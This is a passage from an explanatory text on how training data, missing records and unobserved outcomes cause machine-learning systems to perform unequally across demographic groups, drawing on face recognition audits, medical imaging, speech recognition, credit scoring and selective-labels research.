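The gap between two groups is then the difference in noise plus the difference in bias plus the difference in variance. (With squared error the parts simply add up. When a guess is only right or wrong, the noise and variance terms need weights, because a change of guess sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one.)

Half of the borrowers in group B default, and suppose that 20% of those in group A do. The bank knows nothing else about any of them, so its best estimate of each borrower's chance of defaulting is the default rate of that borrower's group.

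| What the bank uses as its guess for B | Noise | Bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's own rate, estimated from 10 records | 0.25 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.275 |
| B's own rate, estimated from 1,000 records | 0.25 | 0 | 0.00025 | 0.250 |
| One rate for everybody, from unlimited records that are 90% A | 0.25 | 0.073 | 0 | 0.323 |

Going from 10 records to 1,000 nearly eliminates the variance but does not reduce the noise. The noise is 0.25 in group B and 0.16 in group A, because a group in which half the people default is harder to predict. In the last row, the bank uses a single rate of 23% for everybody. This bias arises because the larger group has more influence on a shared rule, and adding records in the same proportions would not change it.

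Plotting a group's error against the number of training examples gives a *learning curve*. Chen and colleagues assume that, once there are enough examples, the curve has this shape:

error with *n* examples = *αn*^(−*β*) + *δ*

The first term shrinks as *n* grows, and it shrinks faster when *β* is larger. The second term, *δ*, is the error that would remain even with unlimited data, from noise and any remaining bias. Each group has its own values for the three parameters. A developer can therefore train on portions of the existing data, fit a curve for each group, and estimate how much of the gap more data would remove. However, *δ* is difficult to estimate because the first term usually dominates at realistic sample sizes.

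One study used census records of 32,561 people to test a program that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. The program missed 38.8% of the men who did and 44.8% of the women. Increasing the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 cut the gap in false negative rates by 40%. The study estimated that with unlimited data of the same kind, a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain in false negative rates and about 8 in false positive rates. These estimates are rough because they extrapolate a fitted curve far beyond the data. The remaining gap was especially wide among managers and executives, where the program missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. One possible reason is that the recorded features explain men's pay in those jobs better than women's.

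A second test used notes on 25,879 intensive-care patients to predict who would die in hospital. White patients made up 70.8% of the data and Hispanic patients 3.4%, yet the program's error was lowest for Hispanic patients. It was highest for patients recorded as "Other", who made up 14.8%. A group's share of the data is evidently a poor guide to how well a program will work for that group. Some of the differences between groups narrowed as the training set grew.

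A program that predicted the ratings in book reviews had a squared error of 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. In the most hopeful result, Chen and colleagues estimated that collecting more reviews for the less represented gender might close this gap completely.

### What Gender Shades found

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known study measuring how programs perform on a group their developers had overlooked. They tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic ones (Iceland, Finland and Sweden), and classified each face as lighter-skinned or darker-skinned using a six-point scale from dermatology. The table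 gives the share of faces that each program misclassified.

| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |

Results for women or darker-skinned people as a whole would have hidden much of this. Face++ did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men but failed on a third of darker-skinned women.

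Buolamwini and Gebru also examined two test sets that researchers were already using. Darker-skinned women made up 7.4% of one, Adience, and 4.4% of the other, IJB-A. A program that misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 1% of everybody else would have an overall error of about 2.5% on a test set with IJB-A's proportions, which looks acceptable. Its error would be about 8% on the *Gender Shades* photographs, where darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the total.

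Reporting results by group solves only part of this problem, because the test set may include too few people from a group to reveal a fault. A program that fails on 10% of pictures of a group has about a 12% chance of making no mistakes on 20 test pictures. Test records also usually come from the same source as the training records, so they leave out the same people, and the results give the developer no reason to look for them.

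The study could not establish why the programs failed because the companies did not disclose their training data. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the error rate on darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. Microsoft said it had expanded its training data, but it had also revised the program, so the improvement can't be credited to data alone.

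### Face recognition in 2025 and 2026

*Gender Shades* tested gender classification, but it is often cited as evidence about face recognition, which is a different task. A face recognition program compares two photographs and scores how similar the faces are. If the score reaches a cutoff, the program treats the faces as belonging to the same person. It can miss a true match (a false negative) or match two different people (a false positive).

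In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported that most of the face recognition algorithms it had tested performed differently across demographic groups. NIST still tests new algorithms, and its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, describes the leading ones as very accurate but says their errors are generally spread unevenly across groups. The differences are much larger for false matches than for misses. False matches are more common for African and Asian faces, for women, and for the old and the very young, with exceptions.

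NIST tested one face recognition algorithm on pairs of photographs of different people of the same sex, age group and country of birth, using a cutoff that gave 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. The false match rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. These two groups differ in sex and age as well as country of birth. *Face Recognition*, a June 2026 presentation by the NIST scientist Patrick Grother, gives results for men aged 20 to 35 only. Among them, the same algorithm's false match rate was still about 15 times as high for pairs of Ghanaian men as for pairs of Polish men.

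Small false match rates matter because a search compares one face with an entire database. NIST gives a hypothetical example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. It assumes that the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for women and 1 in 10 million for men, and that no one is matched with the other sex. A search for a woman who is not in the database then produces an average of 20,000 × 0.00001 = 0.2 false matches, while the same search for a man produces 80,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.008. A thousand searches of each kind would produce about 200 false matches for women and 8 for men, although women are the minority in the database.

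Grother reports that one face recognition program returned a false match in about 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women, against about 1 in 1,300 for East European men. NIST's test database contained more than five times as many East Asian women as East European men, which created more opportunities for false matches but explains only part of the eightyfold difference. The size of such gaps also depends heavily on the program. After an adjustment for the number of people from each group in the database, one program's false match rate for West African women was about 4 times its rate for East European women, and another's was about 60 times.

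The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the Cognitec software that UK police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory reused photographs of 401 volunteers from a 2022 study and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, balanced by sex and ethnicity. The right-hand columns below show how often a search for someone who was not on file returned a false match.

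| Cutoff | Correct person found, all groups | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the false match rate for Black people was more than a hundred times the rate for White people. That multiple is imprecise because the standard error of the rate for White people is as large as the rate itself, but the difference is statistically significant. At 0.90, there were no false matches, but the misses became uneven. The software found 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of White people and 86.9% of Black people. People already in the database are the most exposed to a false match, which could make them suspects in an unrelated case.

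The laboratory did not name the cutoff that police use. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the police setting, which suggests a cutoff of about 0.80 or lower. Police run around 25,000 searches a month. The Home Office says that a trained operator and an investigating officer both check the results, but the laboratory did not test how well those checks work. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the bias had been known for over a year, and that forces successfully argued against a measure to address the bias because the measure produced fewer potential suspects.

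The software was also old. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* says that Cognitec's later versions performed better on West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors in NIST's tests.

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), which used the same volunteers, the new algorithm made no errors for any group at cutoffs between 3052 and 3981 on its own scale. Results differed between groups outside that range. At a cutoff of 7727, it found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) says that this evidence, with other sources, will guide the settings for the new national service.

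A perfect score on these pictures is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee equal results in use. The photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, while police often start from CCTV or doorbell footage. The test database was also about a hundredth the size of the real one, which has about 19 million images. According to NIST's calculations, a larger database gives more chances of a false match at the same cutoff.

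### Chest X-rays

Tests of a finished product can't show how its training data affected the results, because nobody outside the company can change that data. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained their own programs to detect chest diseases, using two large public collections of X-rays. They varied the share of women in the training set from none to all while keeping its size the same, then tested every program on men and women separately.

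Programs did worse on whichever sex was scarce in training. Even when that sex made up 25% of the training data, they performed significantly worse on it, on average, than a program trained on equal numbers of each sex. Because only the mix of sexes changed, this is much stronger evidence that the missing patients caused the errors than any comparison of commercial products.

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) re-examined the same two collections in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray Diagnosis?* They changed the sampling because some patients had many more X-rays than others, and to reduce the effect of wrong labels. They concluded that imbalance was not the only reason the programs served one sex better than the other. Which sex they served better, and by how much, varied strongly between the two collections, so how each hospital system gathered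 or labelled its images probably also contributed.

### Accents and languages

Speech recognition training data can leave people out because of how they speak. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and White Americans. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. The gap was just as large when the speakers used identical phrases, so vocabulary and grammar could not explain it. The researchers traced it to the part of each system that handles sound, and suggested training on more varied speech.

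Some languages have thousands of times more recordings than others, so researchers can estimate how error rates change with the amount of training data. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) did this for OpenAI's Whisper system, which was trained on 680,000 hours of audio, and found that a language's error rate halved for roughly every sixteenfold increase in its training audio. At that rate, a language with 10 hours of audio and an error rate of 40% would need 160 hours to reach 20% and 2,560 hours to reach 10%. Several languages, including Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean, had higher error rates than their hours of audio predicted. One explanation was that these languages have their own scripts and are distant from most of the others in the data, so less of what Whisper learned from those languages carried over.

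In November 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, which transcribes more than 1,600 languages, including about 500 that no speech recognition system had covered before. Meta paid local speakers to record some of the newly covered languages. The largest version gets fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of the languages, so support for a language does not guarantee usable transcripts. Most of the languages with higher error rates have less than ten hours of training audio.

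### Does more data solve the problem?

The usual recommendation is that developers collect more data from the groups they have neglected. The evidence supports this for X-rays, book reviews and most of the world's languages. Unlike many other remedies, adding records for one group need not make the program worse for anyone else.

NIST gives unrepresentative training data as one reason for uneven false matches in face recognition, and adds that developers have not trained their algorithms to equalise the rates. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* also attributes false matches primarily to anatomical similarity between faces, which is present even in flawless photographs. These explanations are compatible, because a program trained on few faces from a region may not have learned which details distinguish them. Underexposure of dark skin also causes missed matches, and more training pictures may not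 prevent these because the camera loses detail before the program receives the image.

In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020), Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer tested whether unbalanced training data explains why face recognition is less accurate for women. They trained 42 networks on sets with seven different proportions of men and women. Networks trained on equal numbers of each were still less accurate for women. The gap was smallest when the training set contained more men than women, but those networks were not the most accurate for either sex.

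Training a separate program for each group doesn't solve a shortage of data, either. When Chen and colleagues tried this in preliminary tests, errors rose for both groups because neither program was trained on the other group's records. People in different groups usually have a lot in common, so a small group often benefits from the large one's data.

Developers can often check in advance whether collecting more data on a group is worthwhile. If the group's error is still falling as the developer trains on more of the existing examples, collecting more will probably help. If the error has leveled off well above the other group's, the developer would do better to examine the features, the labels or the type of model. The check requires some records from the group, so it can't be done for people who are missing from the data altogether.

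## Facts missing from people's records

A bank can hold thousands of records on a group and still know little about each person in it. If most members of group A have ten years of credit history and most members of group B have one, the bank's program has less information to tell B's reliable borrowers from the rest. Its predictions for B are therefore noisier, and adding records of more people with equally short histories won't reduce that noise.

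### Why values go missing

Statisticians classify missing values by the reason for the gap, using a scheme that Donald Rubin proposed in the 1970s. *Still More Shades of Null* (Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with job applicants who are asked for their salary. If random clerical errors erase some answers, the values are *missing completely at random*, and the remaining salaries are a fair sample. If applicants with little experience tend to leave the question blank, and the file records their experience, the values are *missing at random*. Despite the name, this means that other recorded facts explain the gaps. If people leave the question blank because their salary is low, the values are *missing not at random*, because the gap depends on the missing number itself. An employer can't use the file alone to tell the last two cases apart, because that would require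 knowing the missing salaries.

The reasons facts are missing often differ between groups. Women who suspect pay discrimination may leave out their salary more often than men do. Jeong, Wang and Calmon (2021), in *Fairness without Imputation*, looked at a survey of American high-school students and their parents. The parents' answers had 6–7% more gaps for Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander students than for White and Asian students. The difference was 15% on questions about a second caregiver, because more students in the first group lived with a single parent.

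*Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways gaps arise in medical records. Patients with poor access to care have fewer test results. Guidelines based on studies of one group can leave gaps in the records of others. For example, women with heart failure often report fatigue, while men more often report chest pain, so a rule that orders further tests for chest pain will leave more blanks in women's records. Finally, doctors tend to record what they expect to be informative. General practitioners, for example, are more likely to write down a patient's weight if the patient is underweight or overweight.

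### Dropping incomplete records

The simplest response is to discard every record that has a gap. Suppose a hospital has 800 records from group A and 200 from group B, with gaps in 10% of A's and 40% of B's. Discarding them leaves 720 and 120, so B's share falls from 20% to 14%. Group B then counts for less in the average loss and supplies fewer examples to learn from. If the gaps are not random, the remaining patients also differ from those whose records were discarded. The hospital must also still handle new patients whose records are incomplete.

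Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Missing Values*, found that several popular toolkits for detecting unfairness either removed incomplete rows or columns or assumed that somebody had already done so. In a widely used US census dataset of 48,842 people, 7.4% had missing information, usually their occupation or type of employer. Among people with complete records, the share earning more than $50,000 was 20 percentage points higher for men than for women, compared with 11 points among people with incomplete records.

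Martínez-Plumed and colleagues concluded that the incomplete rows were "fairer" and that developers should keep them. Arif Khan and colleagues object that a row of data can't be fair or unfair, because only the model that makes decisions can be. The smaller difference might mean only that few people of either sex without a recorded occupation earned that much. But they agree that developers should keep the rows, because a program trained without these people learns from a population with a wider pay gap than the real one.

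### Filling the gaps

The alternative is *imputation*, which replaces each blank with an estimate, often an average. The choice of average matters. Suppose a clinic has weighed all 900 of its patients in group A, who average 75 kg, but only 50 of its 100 patients in group B, who average 90 kg. All the recorded weights average about 76 kg. The clinic could fill B's 50 blanks with this figure or with B's own average of 90 kg.

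If doctors weighed a random half of group B, the other half should also average about 90 kg. Filling the blanks with 90 is then right, and the overall average of 76 is 14 kg too low. But if doctors weighed only the patients who looked heavy, the others might average 70 kg. In that case B's own average is 20 kg too high, while the overall average is only 6 kg too high. The recorded weights are the same in both cases, so the clinic can't tell from them which figure to use. Jeanselme and colleagues proved the general version of this result. Researchers often use separate averages to protect a disadvantaged group, but the result shows that this can make the errors larger.

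They also tested the methods on the records of 36,296 adults in intensive care. Their program used 67 laboratory tests from a patient's first day to predict death within the following week, and many results were missing because doctors had not ordered the test. They measured performance by the *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

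Filling the blanks with overall averages gave an AUC of 0.745, and using separate averages for Black patients and everyone else gave 0.744. Jeanselme and colleagues supposed that the hospital could give priority care to the 30% of patients with the highest scores. With overall averages, the program missed a smaller share of dying Black patients than of other dying patients, but with separate averages it missed a larger share. A developer who looked only at the AUC would have seen no reason to prefer either method. The test set contained only a tenth of the patients, so the exact size of these gaps is uncertain.

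Another option is to add a feature that marks which values were missing. A blank can be informative, because doctors order more tests for patients who worry them. In the intensive-care data, patients who later died had an average of 7.6 test orders on the first day, compared with 5.7 for survivors. Adding the markers to a more elaborate imputation method raised the AUC from about 0.74 to 0.79. Combining the markers with imputation that also used the patient's group produced the smallest AUC gap between Black and other patients of any method tested, but the largest gap between publicly and privately insured patients.

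*Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) reports a similar gain from marking gaps, which generally led to better predictions than filling them. The task was to predict bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that deliver drugs into a large vein. But marking gaps relies on doctors continuing to order tests as before, and a program that influences their decisions could change that. The markers can also stand in for group membership. If applicants with disabilities often skip a question about disability, a blank answer becomes a sign of disability.

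No method of filling gaps is likely to work everywhere. Jeong and colleagues proved that none can guarantee fairness for every later prediction task. They instead used decision trees, programs that sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and let "missing" count as an answer. Arif Khan and colleagues compared 15 ways of handling gaps in 29,736 runs and found that none was best overall. They removed values from complete data themselves, so the gaps followed patterns they had designed. Developers can try several methods and compare the errors in each group, as Jeanselme and colleagues recommend.

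### When one group is measured less reliably

A recorded value can also be imprecise. For example, a written test may be a less precise measure of applicants who are still learning the language, even if it overrates them as often as it underrates them.

The *reliability* of a measure is the share of its variance (the square of its standard deviation) that reflects true differences between people. Suppose ability has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in both group A and group B, and an employer's test has a reliability of 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. If ability and the test's errors both follow a bell curve, the best prediction moves each score towards the mean:

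predicted ability = 50 + reliability × (test score − 50)

An applicant from group A who scores 75 gets a prediction of 70, while an applicant from group B with the same score gets 60. To reach a prediction of 65, a member of A has to score about 69 and a member of B 87.5.

The predictions have a standard deviation of 10 × √reliability, which is about 8.9 points in A and 6.3 in B. Fewer of B's predictions are therefore far above or below 50.

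| Cutoff | Share of each group with true ability above it | Share of A that passes | Share of B that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 6.7% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| 40 | 84.1% | 86.8% | 94.3% |

At a cutoff of 65, members of A pass about five times as often as members of B, the less well measured group. Among people whose true ability is above 65, the employer accepts about 52% of those in A and 8% of those in B. Yet the predictions are statistically unbiased, and people with a prediction of 65 have an average ability of 65 in both groups. At a cutoff of 40, members of B pass more often because the employer fails to identify many of the group's weakest applicants. Poor measurement therefore reduces a group's chances most when places are scarce.

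Economists call this kind of reasoning *statistical discrimination*. *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (Hinsch, 2026) cites two 1972 papers on it, by Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow. In Phelps's theory, an unprejudiced employer relies more on a group's average when the test is less informative about its members. A lower average then does extra harm. If B's mean were 45, the applicant from B who scored 75 would get a prediction of 57 instead of 60.

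Hinsch imagines a well-qualified woman telling an employer, "Don't judge me by my group!" He attributes the problem to the employer having too little information, not to the use of probabilities. In the example, a test as reliable for B as for A would eliminate the difference.

### Thin credit files

Credit scores show how much unequal information can matter. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) combined the credit bureau TransUnion's reports on 50 million anonymised US consumers with property records and marketing data. They tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default among mortgage applicants. Rejected applicants have no mortgage to repay, so the researchers counted as default any payment at least 90 days late on other borrowing, such as credit cards and car loans.

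The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the lowest-income quarter of applicants than for the rest. One reason was that more of the minority and low-income applicants had *thin files*, with few accounts or only a short history. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were roughly twice as likely as other consumers to have only one or two accounts.

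Past defaults also made an applicant's future repayment harder to predict, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have a serious default on file. In what they called a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Blattner and Nelson estimated that differences in the number of accounts, length of history, types of loan and past defaults explained 46% to 53% of the accuracy gap. That estimate covers more than missing facts, since lenders do have information about past defaults.

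Most of the remaining gap was among people who had never defaulted. Some lenders may not report missed payments, and minority and low-income borrowers may have less stable incomes, which makes a first default harder to predict. Adding data on payday loans, which ordinary credit reports often omit, did not narrow the gap.

Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 features. They tried training a separate model for each group and tried reweighting, but both changes had virtually no effect on the gap between groups. These remedies can help when a shared model fits the larger group better. Here, credit history predicted default in much the same way in every group, but the smaller groups' records contained less information.

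To estimate the effect on applicants, the researchers built an economic model of a mortgage lender. In the model, the random error in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times that of other applicants. Making the scores equally precise would reduce the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people who had been rejected even though lending to them made economic sense. These figures come from simulations and depend on the model's assumptions, including that both risk and error follow bell curves. But they suggest that better records could benefit lenders as well as applicants. Without better records the problem can persist, because refusing a loan to someone with a thin file also denies them a chance to add to it.

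### Deleting the protected attribute

Developers sometimes deliberately withhold a person's race or sex from a program, since a program without that information seems unable to discriminate by it. Researchers call this approach *fairness through unawareness*. Germany's largest credit bureau, Schufa, follows it by excluding gender from its scores.

But other features often reveal the missing one. In the University of Helsinki's *Algorithms can be biased if trained on biased data*, Žliobaitė gives word use as an example of a hint that a program might use to infer someone's ethnic background. Combining several weak hints makes the guess more accurate. Suppose groups A and B are equally large, and a hint appears in 70% of B's records and 30% of A's. Guessing the group from that hint alone would be right 70% of the time. With nine such independent hints, guessing by majority would be right 90%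 of the time.

A program can penalize a group without explicitly guessing who belongs to it. Suppose groups A and B are equally large and perform equally well, but managers rate every member of B 10 points too low. Suppose also that 90% of B and 10% of A live in the north of the city. If a program trained on these ratings receives group membership, it can learn to subtract 10 points for B and nothing for living in the north, and the developer can then remove the 10-point penalty. Without group membership, the program learns to penalize the address instead. Ratings are on average 9 points too low in the north and 1 point too low in the south, so it marks northerners down by 8 points relative to southerners, including northerners who belong to A.

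Žliobaitė therefore argues that developers need the protected attribute during training to work out how much of an observed inequality is justifiable, but that the finished program should not use it. With this method, someone has to judge which differences are unjustified. In the example, no one could tell from the ratings alone that the 10 points reflected prejudice.

Using the attribute in training and hiding it afterwards has its own risks. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) describes a simulated employer that had hired people only for their work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. An ordinary program trained on these decisions was 96% accurate, but it hired women at only 26% of the rate for men. The researchers then used a method that equalises hiring rates without giving the finished program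 data on anyone's sex. It did so by favouring long hair, which was more common among women and irrelevant to the job. The new program rejected several short-haired women with 12 or more years of experience and accepted some long-haired men with less, and accuracy fell to 74%.

Lipton and colleagues show that separate cutoffs for men and women would achieve the same hiring rates more accurately, and that the employer would always choose the stronger candidate within each sex. But this openly treats people differently by sex, which deleting sex from the records is meant to prevent.

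Deleting group membership can also make predictions worse when data quality differs between groups. Suppose the employer with the unreliable test could not see group membership and fitted one straight-line formula to equal numbers of people from A and B. The formula would multiply every score's distance from 50 by about 0.53. The typical error would rise from 4.5 to 5.4 points in A and from 7.7 to 8.0 in B. At a cutoff of 65, about 0.6% of A and 3.8% of B would pass, so the advantage would switch to the group with the noisier scores. The employer might still prefer this rule because it treats equal test scores equally.

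In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied a program that predicts colorectal cancer partly from reported family history, the quality of which varied by race. Adding each person's race as an input improved the predictions and raised the share of Black participants in the high-risk group. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, which covered 522,105 primary care patients, found that the completeness of family history records differed by sex, race, ethnicity and preferred language. A tool that identifies patients by their recorded family history will miss people whose history is not in their records.

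### When deletion is justified

Sometimes the protected attribute should be left out. Doctors long used a formula for kidney function that raised the result for Black patients by about 16%. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, the adjustment was based on a conjecture that Black Americans have more muscle, and it delayed diagnoses and eligibility for transplants. If a patient needs a result below 20 to qualify for a transplant, for instance, an unadjusted result of 18 would qualify, but the adjusted result of about 21 would not. The case for using race in the cancer program is stronger because researchers identified a specific fault in the data and showed that including race improved predictions.

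Some objections to including race in a model would remain even if it improved accuracy. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* describes the worry that including race makes a social category look biological, and that doctors will judge individuals by their group's average. It also describes the opposing concern that leaving race out could lower accuracy, especially for minority patients.

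Hinsch, a critic of unawareness, grants that it has contributed significantly to the fight against discrimination since the 1960s. A ban on using race or sex is easy to state, and it stops an employer from openly applying a different rule to each group. It may also work well where the remaining features reveal little about race or sex. Blattner and Nelson cite earlier research that found the variables in typical credit-scoring models did not act as proxies for race or ethnicity. But a ban doesn't always help the people it is meant to protect. Hinsch considers the evidence on credit inconclusive but thinks women may often be lower-risk borrowers than men, in which case including gender could improve their scores.

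A company can withhold a protected attribute from its program and still keep it in a separate file for testing. If it deletes the attribute everywhere, it can no longer compare error rates between groups directly. Blattner and Nelson's credit data did not include race, so they had to infer it from people's names and addresses before they could measure the gap.

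## Outcomes never observed, and systems that collect their own data

A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its records have *selective labels*, which exist only for cases decided one way. Courts have the same problem with defendants they keep in jail before trial, and employers have it with candidates they reject. A bank can't fill this gap by asking the applicant, as it sometimes can with a blank in the applicant's file, because the loan was never made.

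### Which mistakes experience corrects

Suppose a lender earns $30 from each borrower who repays and loses $70 on each who defaults. It breaks even when 70% of borrowers repay, so it lends only to applicants it thinks have at least a 70% chance of repaying. It believes that 60% of group B would repay, but the true figure is 80%.

The lender estimates that 60% of group B would repay. At that rate, loans to the group would lose an average of $10 each, so the lender makes none. The loans would actually earn an average of $10 each, but without repayment data to correct its estimate, the lender can go on refusing members of group B indefinitely.

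The opposite mistake, overestimating a group's repayment rate, doesn't last. Suppose 8 of the lender's first 10 borrowers from group C repay, so it estimates the group's repayment rate at 80% when the true rate is 60%. It lends to 20 more, and 12 of them repay. Its record is now 20 out of 30, or 67%, so it stops lending to group C, after the mistake has cost it $200.

This is *one-sided feedback*, in which a lender learns only about the people it accepts. If it underestimates a group's repayment rate and stops lending to the group, it never discovers the mistake, whereas it would correct an overestimate as loans defaulted. Chance can shut out a group in this way without any prejudice, and is more likely to do so when the group has few early borrowers. If the lender based its view of group B on 10 early borrowers, there was a 12% chance that fewer than 7 of them would repay, even with a true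 rate of 80%. With 100 early borrowers, the chance of a rate below 70% would have been under 1%.

Retraining on accepted cases can make an error worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a minimal example in which a program has one weight. If the weight is positive, the program accepts only people whose single feature equals 1, all of whom have the label 1. On those records a higher weight always gives a lower loss, so retraining pushes the weight to the highest value allowed, and the data contain nobody whose outcome could show that it is too high.

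Selective labels also distort checks for fairness. A lender might want to know, for each group, what share of the people who would repay get a loan. If it looks only at people it accepted, the answer is 100% for every group, however many reliable applicants it refused. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to measure disparities only among accepted people, and considers using a second program to predict the missing outcomes, though that program too has to learn from accepted people.

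In medicine, developers often count untested patients as healthy. Suppose 10% of men and 10% of women have a disease, and doctors test a random 80% of the men but only 40% of the women. The records will show the disease in 8% of men and 4% of women. A program trained on these records will estimate women's risk at half of men's. If doctors use it to decide whom to test, they may test even fewer women.

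In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) replaced the "healthy" labels assumed for untested patients with estimated probabilities of illness, adjusted using each patient's estimated chance of being tested. In simulations and a partly simulated sepsis experiment, this reduced differences in performance between groups, and overall accuracy was no lower than with the methods they compared it with. But the method can't learn anything about patients who had no chance of being tested.

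### Making rare approvals count for more

One standard correction is *inverse-propensity weighting*, which weights each observed case by one divided by its probability of being observed. If a lender approves 80% of applicants with a long credit history and 10% of those with a short one, and observes repayment only for those it approves, each approved applicant gets a weight of 1.25 in the first group and 10 in the second.

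| Credit history | Applicants | Loans | Repaid | Weight of each loan | Weighted loans | Weighted repayments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 500 | 400 | 360 | 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 | 500 | 450 |
| Short | 500 | 50 | 35 | 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 | 500 | 350 |

Among the actual borrowers, 395 of 450 repaid, or 88%. The weighted repayment rate is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%, which is an estimate of the rate if the lender had approved everyone.

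The estimate is right only if the 50 borrowers with short histories resemble the 450 whom the lender refused. If loan officers met the applicants and approved those who seemed most reliable, the 70% repayment rate is too high for the rest, and the weights can't correct this because the officers' impressions are not in the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies such cases, including those where a judge has information that the program lacks. In these cases, the data may support only a range of answers.

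The method also requires every kind of applicant to have some chance of approval. If the lender never approves anyone in group B, the weight would be 1 ÷ 0, and there would be no loans to apply it to. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that this is rarely a reasonable assumption with selective labels, because the people decision-makers are surest about refusing never enter the labelled data. In New Hampshire, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. A program can still give such a defendant a score, but it must extrapolate from people who were eligible.

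Even when the requirement holds, small probabilities make the estimate unstable. In the table, one more default among borrowers with short histories would lower the estimate by 1 percentage point. If the lender had approved only 1% of them, each of the 5 loans would have counted as 100, and one more default would have lowered the estimate by 10 points. In *Don't Throw It Away!*, Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) point out that when a program learns continually from such weighted data, the same person may get very different decisions at different times.

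De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling in some missing outcomes with expert judgment. If experts almost always refuse a certain kind of case, the developer records the outcome the experts expected and uses weighting for the rest. They tested this method on 83,311 referrals to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the county learns much less about a family if a call worker decides not to investigate. The method made no difference to overall performance on the real data, probably because the experts were confident about few of the calls they screened out. It helped considerably when the researchers altered the data so that confident refusals were common and correct.

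This remedy would harm group B. The lender refuses every member of the group, so the developer would mistake its consistency for expertise and add a false record of default for each of them. De-Arteaga and colleagues assume that consistent experts are right, and leave shared prejudice to later work.

### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

Another approach uses disagreements between decision-makers. Suppose a bank randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to a strict loan officer and 1,000 to a lenient one. The strict officer approves 600, of whom 540 repay. The lenient officer approves 800, of whom 680 repay. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, the 200 extra loans produced 140 more repayments. Borderline applicants therefore repay 70% of the time, just enough for the bank.

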